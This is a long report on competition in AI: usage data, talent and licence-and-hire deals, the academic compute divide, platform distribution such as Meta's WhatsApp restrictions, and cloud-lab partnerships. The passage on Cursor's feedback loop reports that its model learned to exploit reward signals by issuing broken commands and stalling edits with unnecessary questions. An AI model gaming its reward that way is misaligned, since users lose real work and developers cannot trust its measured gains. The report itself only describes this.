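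Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested this at Cliqz, a small German search engine. They sampled 5,000 queries across five bands of popularity, from the most common to the rarest. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for each query with 12 different amounts of data, from all its records of past clicks down to 0.1% of them. Human assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

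For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was still improving at 100% of the data, and Cliqz's results were clearly worse than Google's. People typed each of the rarest queries only about once a week, so a small search engine has very little to learn from.

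The experiment shows that data matters, but its method may overstate the effect. To simulate having less data, the researchers reduced each click count proportionally and rounded down, so a page with only one recorded click lost it at the first reduction. They consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, including that an algorithm trained on less data would also have been worse. They could not test whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had had Google's data, and Cliqz closed shortly afterwards.

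Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, addressed that question for a much larger competitor. Using Microsoft's internal logs, they estimated that having Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. They found a logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the click rate. A company with a billion queries therefore needs another billion to gain as much as a company with a million gains from another million. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

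The two results are compatible because Cliqz was tiny and Bing already has a great deal of data. A lack of click records may hurt a new search engine badly but the second-largest one only slightly. This difference matters for the court order that makes Google share some of its search data. But the estimate for Bing may leave out the value of having more data about each user. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found at Yahoo that such data made learning across users more efficient, so counting queries alone can understate the advantage of a company that knows its users well.

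Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better search results attract users. They paid some Google users to try Bing and secretly reversed the order of its ordinary results for part of the group. Those people rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop was too small to distinguish from chance in their sample, though the data would also fit a fall of up to nine points. In desktop search, the link from a better product to more users therefore looks weaker than the link from more data to a better product.

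### How much usage data improves AI

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has built the first part of the loop. The tool suggests changes to a program, and the programmer keeps them, undoes them or complains. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these exchanges, converts them into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version before releasing it. It can release one every five hours.

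The measured gains were small. Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to a summary on daily.dev. The model also learned to exploit the feedback signals. It sometimes issued broken commands, which avoided a bad score, or delayed edits by asking unnecessary questions. A 2% gain from one round of training could add up if it recurs, but nobody has published how long such gains continue. The figures also don't show whether the better model brought Cursor more customers.

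The *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (2026) provides another measurement, from a shopping search system that finds products from pictures and text. When engineers increased the training data from 30% to 100% of what they had, the system's average score rose from 46.3% to 49.0%. Removing the data from real users' searches lowered the score by only 0.78 points. More data helped, but most of the benefit did not depend on having data from live traffic.

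Researchers have shown that training on user conversations can improve general chatbots, but not that doing so continuously gives the largest provider a growing lead. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on real conversations, but its experiments used a fixed dataset and did not test its prediction that a continuously learning model would bring "major gains". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that models followed instructions better after learning from users' replies in WildChat, a published collection of conversations that any developer can use.

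Both methods are recent. The same 2026 paper says that the field still lacks effective ways to learn directly from user interactions, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that models in general use gain nothing from the tasks they are given after release. Cursor is an exception to the second claim. Large developers may also have unpublished methods. Providers' terms limit which customers' conversations the providers can use.

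### Data made to order

Developers can also pay for data that no platform has. They hire doctors, lawyers or programmers to write example answers and grade the model's attempts. They also build practice environments in which software checks the result, for example by running a program the model has written.

Expert work is expensive and likely to become more so, because finding faults in better models takes better experts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested ways to use less of it, though on only two tasks. Experts gave written comments, and a second model learned to imitate their judgement and did most of the grading. Retraining this grader on the comments required up to 20 times less expert supervision and achieved nearly the full benefit. Showing it the comments as examples, without retraining, required up to 50 times less but achieved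 only about a third of the benefit.

Synthetic tasks, which existing models write, depend less on experts and more on compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many of them for Composer 2.5, its May 2026 model, as for the previous version. In one kind of task, the model had to delete a feature from an application, clean up what was left and check that everything still worked. Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Cursor had not paid for the pretraining, because it started from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, as Chowdhry (2026) notes in *Cursor*.

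### Labs that began without a platform

OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the two models ahead of Cursor's, had no search engine or social network when they started. They reached the frontier on scraped pages, books, licensed archives and data made to order, while Meta and Amazon, which have private platform data, were behind both. This is strong evidence that a company doesn't need to own a platform to build a frontier model.

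It is weaker evidence about who can do so next. OpenAI and Anthropic copied much of the web before many publishers began to refuse, and they keep what they learned from it. OpenAI now has a vast user base, so it too will benefit if the feedback loop proves powerful for chatbots. Google's records may matter more for products that search the live web or know a user's habits than for a model's general ability.

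A new developer can buy most of the data it needs, which opens AI development to anyone with enough capital. Some of the money goes to authors, publishers and hired experts, but they get no say in how a company uses the model they helped to train.

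## Researchers and engineers: who employs them and what they can study

A developer with enough chips and data still needs people who know how to use them, and few people do. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, attribute this scarcity partly to deep learning itself, the technique behind today's frontier models. Researchers only partly understand why it works so well and have written down little of what they know about it, so newcomers learn through a doctorate or years of practice.

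A small part of this knowledge is how to allow for chance, since two training runs with the same settings but different random starting points end with slightly different scores. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave research problems to experienced AI researchers, and the best of them measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. That can be explained in a sentence, but it is harder to teach what tends to go wrong in a run on tens of thousands of chips, because people can only practise on such runs at a company with that many chips.

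Those companies guard what they learn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A researcher who moves to a competitor takes some of that information along, which helps explain how much competitors will pay to hire researchers.

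### Where new doctorates go and what researchers earn

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts the first jobs of people who complete AI doctorates in the United States and Canada.

| First employer | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%, because it hired about as many people as before while academia hired nearly twice as many. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That is true for new graduates, but the figures leave out professors who move to companies. An earlier count cited by Ahmed and Wahed found that large firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The supply of new graduates also depends on immigration, since 55% of those who earned doctorates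 in AI software fields in the United States in 2024 came from abroad.

Pay for the most sought-after researchers jumped in 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half as much. At OpenAI, stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal.

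Most experts cost far less. In a 2026 study, Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, or about $240,000 for a year of full-time work. These experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

Deitke's reported offer works out at $62.5 million a year, or 0.09% of Meta's $72.2 billion of capital spending in 2025. If his judgement made that spending just 0.1% more productive, the offer would pay for itself. He would be worth much less to a university with a few hundred chips, so it is rational for companies with far more compute to outbid everyone else for researchers.

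### How a licence-and-hire deal works

A large company that wants a whole team can license a start-up's technology and hire its key staff without buying the company. The large company gets people who already work well together, and the right to keep using the code and models they built. The founders get jobs, high pay and far more compute, and the start-up can use the licence fee to pay its investors. The sums below come from press reports.

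| Deal | Date | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion |

Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before to build its own frontier models and a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses.

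Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, was one of the few start-ups training large models from scratch. Its founders and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees then left for Google as part of a deal between the companies. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while working at Google earlier. Users kept the service after the deal, but the company stopped trying to build its own large models and relied more on other developers' models.

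Windsurf made an AI coding tool. Anthropic had already cut off most of its direct access to Claude when OpenAI's agreement to buy the company for about $3 billion collapsed. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and about 40 others in a $2.4 billion deal. According to TechCrunch, roughly half the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired, an average of about $30 million each. About 250 employees stayed behind. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the business, including the product and its customers, and promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds. Within a month Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

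In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays for everyone's shares and takes on the whole business. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer can hire only the people it wants. What the remaining employees receive depends on how the start-up divides the licence fee, and customers have to rely on whoever runs the product afterwards.

These deals can also avoid advance review by competition authorities. American law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, and all three deals cost several times the usual threshold of roughly $120 million. But hiring people transfers no shares, and a start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology, so companies generally treat neither as a purchase they must report. The authorities can still investigate afterwards, but by then the team has already moved.

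Regulators have begun to treat these deals as possible mergers. In September 2024 Britain's CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Two months later Germany's competition authority agreed that such a deal could be a merger, but found it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its review after a court ruling limited its power to accept cases from member states that lacked the power to review them.

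In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission looked into the Inflection deal and the Justice Department looked into Google's deal with Character.AI, according to press reports. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that it would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid review. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia had agreed to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hire its leaders, for a reported $20 billion.

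The British and German decisions make it harder to argue that a licence-and-hire deal falls outside merger law. But they are a weak deterrent, because a young company nearly always has a small market share, and a regulator that reviews deals one at a time may clear all of them.

### The compute divide in universities

Ahmed and Wahed's study is the best-known attempt to measure what the rise of deep learning did to academic research. Its starting point is 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips (GPUs) unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a method many researchers had thought impractical. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI, and the other 47 covered fields that deep learning had affected much less.

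They then used a synthetic-control method, which builds an artificial comparison group. A statistical model used data from the 47 other conferences and each AI conference's record before 2012 to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published at that AI conference without the breakthrough. The estimated effect is the actual number minus the prediction, averaged over the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012.

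| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the prediction | Same, with credit split among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

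The middle column counts a paper once for each group with an author on it, so a paper by Google and Stanford raises both totals. Companies gained mostly through joint papers with universities. They published 26 more per conference each year with the top 50 universities, but only four more with those ranked 301–500.

The method passed two checks. It found no effect when Ahmed and Wahed moved the date of the breakthrough to 2009, and none at software engineering conferences. The size of the gain for elite universities is less certain, because it fell from 40 papers to 19 when they used a different university ranking. The model adjusts for the size of each conference, and AI conferences grew enormously, so a university that "lost" papers may have published more than before, but fewer than expected at a conference of that size.

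It is harder to show that compute caused the divergence. The 2012 result also set off a rush of hiring and investment, which would have favoured rich institutions even if chips had been free. For evidence, Ahmed and Wahed analysed the text of the papers and found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. That finding fits their explanation but does not rule out the others.

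Later surveys measured academics' access to compute directly. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that a typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time. One professor's college had no cluster, only four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer. Renting did not make up for the shortage, since 85% of academics in a 2024 survey had no cloud budget, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

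In Ahmed and Wahed's data, which end in 2019, elite universities were gaining alongside companies. But Epoch AI identified no notable AI model from academia in 2024, and Stanford HAI now attributes more than 90% of notable models to industry.

Academics can still do influential work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations, but found no strong link between compute and whether the researchers worked in industry or academia. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title for language-processing papers. These studies can't count the experiments academics never ran because they lacked the chips, or the results companies didn't publish.

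Academics most lack the ability to study the internal workings of frontier models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, notes that API access alone to a model like GPT-4 limits what researchers can investigate. Some researchers collaborate with companies that have tens of thousands of GPUs, but they cannot always publish the results. A public pilot scheme has helped about 900 American research teams and educators.

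### AI systems as researchers

The shortage of researchers would matter less if AI could do their work. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models could do part of it, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They set eight AI research problems, such as choosing pretraining data, and allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 for each. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a second model wrote the code so that coding skill would not distort the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

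The main measure is a compute multiplier, the number of chip-hours the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the number the model needed. If the expert used 40 chip-hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

The tasks were small and easy to score, unlike much frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but the human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not have required invention. The researchers also chose the problems themselves, and they acknowledge that choosing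 problems is a large part of research skill.

Claude led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic said none of the work was fully autonomous. The 26% is the company's own estimate and relies on ratings by its own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that deciding which problems are worth working on is the job of the company's most senior staff.

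In an outside investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Labs therefore need fewer hours of skilled work for each experiment, but talent is still a bottleneck because they need people who can tell which experiments matter.

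Compute may now be able to replace scarce researchers and engineers, which would favour whoever owns it. Reuters reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Few organisations could afford to run that many. Large companies would also gain far more computing capacity than universities if the 2.3 multiplier held at every scale. A university's four GPUs would do the work of about nine, and a company's 10,000 would do the work of 23,000. Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved on a single chip, so the figures for large clusters could be quite different.

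The other reading is that expertise becomes affordable for everyone. A university group that could never hire a researcher from OpenAI can afford $282. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, though specialists got more work out of the tool for each instruction. Anthropic takes both possibilities seriously. In its scenarios, as summarised by The Decoder, 100-person firms do the work of 10,000 people or more, or AI improves itself at a pace limited only by compute.

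Each reading can be right about a different kind of research. On a problem that fits on a few chips, cheap expertise removes most of a small team's disadvantage. On a frontier model, it removes the shortage of people but not the shortage of chips. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, which suggests that much of that progress depends on something other than labour.

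*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a more direct test: tracking how much of a lab's research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour. Epoch AI put the staff share of development costs at 29–49%. If that share falls sharply while progress speeds up, compute is probably replacing people, unless chips have become more expensive.

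## How search, social media and mobile businesses carry AI to users

A developer with enough chips, data and researchers still has to find users. A start-up must persuade each person to visit a website or install an app, while a platform company can add AI to a product people already open every day. Platform companies do this in five main ways.

| Method | What the user sees | What a rival must do to match it | Where it fails |
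|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | One assistant responds to a button or spoken phrase | Persuade people to change the setting, or pay the device maker for the position | People who prefer another assistant open its app instead |
| Preinstallation | An app that was on the phone when they bought it | Win a download, or pay the phone maker | People can easily ignore an icon |
| Bundling | AI features in a subscription they already have, sometimes at a higher price | Sell a second subscription to someone who has already paid for AI | Customers resent the price rise or use something else |
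| Placement in search | A written answer above the links | Get people to start somewhere other than the search engine | Bad answers damage trust in the search engine |
| Control over other apps | Fewer assistants, or rival assistants that can do less | Get access from a competitor, or help from a regulator | People use the rival elsewhere, or a regulator steps in |

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. Allcott and colleagues found that asking Google users to choose between search engines raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. About a third of the people they paid to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep using it. A default therefore works partly by keeping people from finding out whether they would like the alternative. Making another AI assistant the default should have less effect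 against ChatGPT, because many people have already tried it.

Bundling has a mixed record. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its household Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the American price by $3 a month. Australia's competition regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had not made clear to about 2.7 million customers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Most business customers who already have Word and Outlook do not have the fuller workplace version of Copilot, which costs extra. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for it, about 3% of its more than 450 million business subscriptions.

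### Google Search and Android

Google began showing AI Overviews above its search results to American users in May 2024, with no download or sign-up required. Some early ones gave absurd advice, such as putting glue on pizza, and Google reduced the range of searches that produced them. It later expanded the feature to more than 200 countries and territories, and by July 2025 it reported over 2 billion monthly users. By that count, Google had put AI in front of more people than any chatbot company had, though many of them had only run a search and read the results.

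These answers also keep people on Google. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. Some of that gap probably comes from the kind of question that triggers a summary, since simple factual questions need fewer clicks anyway.

Google released its Gemini assistant as a phone app in February 2024 and let Android users choose it in place of the older Google Assistant. Gemini became the default on Google's Pixel 9 that August and on Samsung's Galaxy S25 in January 2025. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google paid Samsung every month to preinstall it. At the same hearings, an executive of Perplexity, an AI search start-up, said Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity's assistant the default on its phones but that its contract with Google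 prevented this. In September 2025 a US court barred Google from making such deals exclusive.

The Gemini app had roughly 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and passed 1 billion in August 2026, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Distribution can't explain all of that growth. About 200 million of the new users arrived between July and October 2025, when Google released a popular image editor nicknamed Nano Banana. Android was no bigger than before, but the app had improved. Google was also moving people from the old Assistant to Gemini during those months, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the move and how much from the better app.

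### Apple and Siri

Apple had more than two billion devices in use but no model as good as its competitors'. It promised a much better version of its assistant, Siri, in June 2024 and postponed the main features the following March. In the meantime it connected Siri to ChatGPT, which could answer questions that users agreed to send it.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini. Apple said it had evaluated the options and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. The models were to run on Apple's devices and private cloud system and power features including a more personalised Siri. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year.

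Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to court documents. Google pays for this position because searches earn it advertising revenue. But Apple pays Google for the model behind Siri, because an answer from Siri uses computing power and gives Google no obvious place for an advertisement.

Siri users remain Apple's customers, and Apple can change supplier when the agreement ends. Apple has therefore kept its audience without having a frontier model of its own. Competing developers have to win over a single buyer, and any that fail are excluded from the built-in assistant on every iPhone. The agreement also means that Google's models power the main built-in assistants on both of the world's major phone systems.

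Apple also controls what other assistants can do on its devices. An iPhone owner can install ChatGPT or Claude, but holding down the side button has traditionally opened Siri. In December 2025, when a new competition law took effect in Japan, Apple began letting users there assign the button to another company's assistant.

### Meta's restrictions on WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, which lets an airline, for example, send a passenger a boarding pass. AI companies used the same API to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, named ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke among them in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

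In March 2025 Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation that July, on the grounds that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on its users. On 15 October Meta banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp, according to Verdict.

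The Italian Competition Authority acted first, announcing on 24 December 2025 that Meta had to suspend the new terms at once because they might cause "serious and irreparable harm" to competition while the investigation continued (*Meta AI*, 2025). The European Commission had opened its own case for the rest of the European Economic Area three weeks earlier. In March 2026 Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered them one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

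Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which thought the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or June 2029, whichever comes first. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported that Italy closed its own case that week because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy in April.

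Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

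Meta's main complaint is that OpenAI and other very large companies now get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. This is a fair objection to free access for OpenAI, which could afford a fee, but a weaker one for a start-up. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

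The final decision may depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rivals or merely useful. The law firm Steptoe explains that EU law makes it easier to condemn a dominant company for withdrawing access than for never granting it, which weakens Meta's case. But it also notes that when the Commission issued a similar interim order against the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended it within months.

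The evidence suggests that some AI companies need WhatsApp more than others. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT lost access to WhatsApp in January 2026 and kept growing. A small company whose assistant is used mainly through WhatsApp has no comparable audience elsewhere.

### Which assistants people use

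Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated the audiences of the leading assistants in May 2026. IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives the figures.

| Assistant | Audience its owner already had | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | Over 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | Google Search, Android, Gmail | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | None | 245 million | 10.3% |
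| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook | Not given | Under 5% |
| Grok | X | Not given | Under 5% |

ChatGPT's share of monthly assistant users had fallen below half for the first time, but it had not lost users. OpenAI's own count rose from 900 million weekly users in February to about 1.2 billion in November. The shares appear to be based on the sum of every assistant's monthly users, about 2.4 billion, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. When ChatGPT users try a second assistant, ChatGPT's share falls even if they use it as much as before.

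Other measures give quite different results. International Business Times, citing the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, reports that Gemini had about 25% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites in autumn 2026 and Claude had 11.7% in October. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite, which used Similarweb data to count sessions on both websites and apps. Graphite found that ChatGPT had about 81% of the total for six chatbots in September and that no rival reached 10%.

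Gemini therefore had about 60% as many monthly users as ChatGPT but less than an eighth as many sessions. The estimates come from different firms and months, and they may miss requests made to Gemini inside other Google products. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Google's distribution has been more effective at getting people to try Gemini than at getting them to use it regularly.

Gemini is nonetheless the clear success among the platform companies' assistants. Meta said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across its apps, yet it has under 5% in Sensor Tower's count. Both figures can be right if most of those people used it occasionally inside WhatsApp or Instagram and seldom opened it on its own. Grok has a social network behind it, but its growth largely stalled in 2026. Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users across its Copilot products in October 2025,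 although Windows runs on more than a billion devices.

Of the four, only Gemini had both a very large existing audience and, for much of this period, a model close to the best available. Distribution seems to help most when the product can already compete without it, though four companies are too few to prove this.

### Wheeler's open-internet argument

Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted rules in 2015 that required broadband companies to treat all internet traffic equally. In *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argued that today's largest technology companies owed their rise to that kind of openness. As start-ups, they could reach anyone with a connection without a network owner's permission. Once they were dominant, they built "closed discriminatory superstructures atop the open internet" and used their control of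 data and distribution to favour their own products. Wheeler argued that the same companies now lead in AI and appear to be behaving the same way there.

Wheeler wants regulators to keep data, computing power and models open. If a few companies control these, other businesses will struggle to build the applications that make AI useful. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a version of the speech, cites research that found closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones were often cheaper.

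The WhatsApp case fits this argument closely. Meta opened an API, other companies built services on it, and Meta shut out the ones that competed with its own assistant. Google's contracts with phone makers fit too, though Google had to pay for its position on the phones.

ChatGPT and Claude fit this pattern much less well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a plain website, and it became the world's most popular assistant while competing with companies that owned search engines, phone operating systems and social networks. This may be because OpenAI launched before those companies had an assistant to offer their users. Claude's growth is harder to explain that way. Its share of worldwide chatbot web visits rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026, after Google, Meta and Microsoft had already put assistants into their main products. In the United States its share reached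 14.8%, close to Gemini's 16.5%.

This undermines the prediction that the old platform companies will inherit AI's users, but it supports Wheeler's view of openness. Both newcomers reached people through web browsers and app stores, many of them run by Google and Apple, which allowed this. The newcomers might have struggled if Google and Apple had treated them as Meta treated rivals on WhatsApp.

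In Wheeler's example of a closed model causing trouble, OpenAI changed its GPT-3.5 service and left hundreds of applications with costly migrations. OpenAI was not an incumbent of the platform era, so a company evidently does not have to be one to gain this kind of control. OpenAI has also begun to build its own distribution. In October 2025 it released a web browser and started letting other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT, where it decides which apps users can reach.

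## Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals of AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic found their users without owning a platform, but they run their models mostly on computers owned by larger companies. Some of those companies also own shares in the labs, resell their models and compete with them. The terms of these partnerships partly determine whether the labs are new centres of power or extensions of the old ones.

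### How the money moves

In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over the next decade on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Five gigawatts is more than twice the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

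A cloud company's investment gives the AI lab cash and the cloud company a stake in the lab. Some later payments depend on how much computing capacity the lab takes up. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets capacity milestones.

The lab then spends money on the investor's cloud. Critics call this circular, because the cloud company may record some of its own investment as sales. But even if Amazon invested the full $25 billion, that would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

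The cloud company also resells the lab's model for a share of the revenue. A business that already rents storage from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can add Claude to the same account, so the lab reaches customers it might not have won on its own. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

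Cloud companies and AI labs also compete for the same customers. Google sells Gemini, Microsoft sells Copilot and Amazon has its own models. All three also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. A cloud company can therefore lose a customer to a lab and still earn money from the lab's computing bill, from commission on the lab's sales and from the rising value of its shares in the lab.

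### What investors gain and how regulators have responded

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the FTC, the partnerships had by then involved more than $20 billion of investment.

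FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees, as quoted in Investing.com's *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). A consultation right lets an investor comment before the lab makes an important decision, while a control right may let the investor block the decision. An exclusivity right limits which other clouds the lab can use or sell through.

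FTC staff identified several ways the partnerships could harm competition. They might make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, as MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) summarises. They could also make it expensive for a lab to change supplier, because of its contracts and because software tuned for one company's chips needs work to run well on another's. And a cloud company could learn technical and business secrets from a lab it competes with.

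These were warnings about possible effects, and the FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners partly dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman a few days later. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

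Britain's CMA examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers and blocked none of them. In 2024 it found that Anthropic did too little business in Britain for the CMA to review Amazon's investment, and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since taken control.

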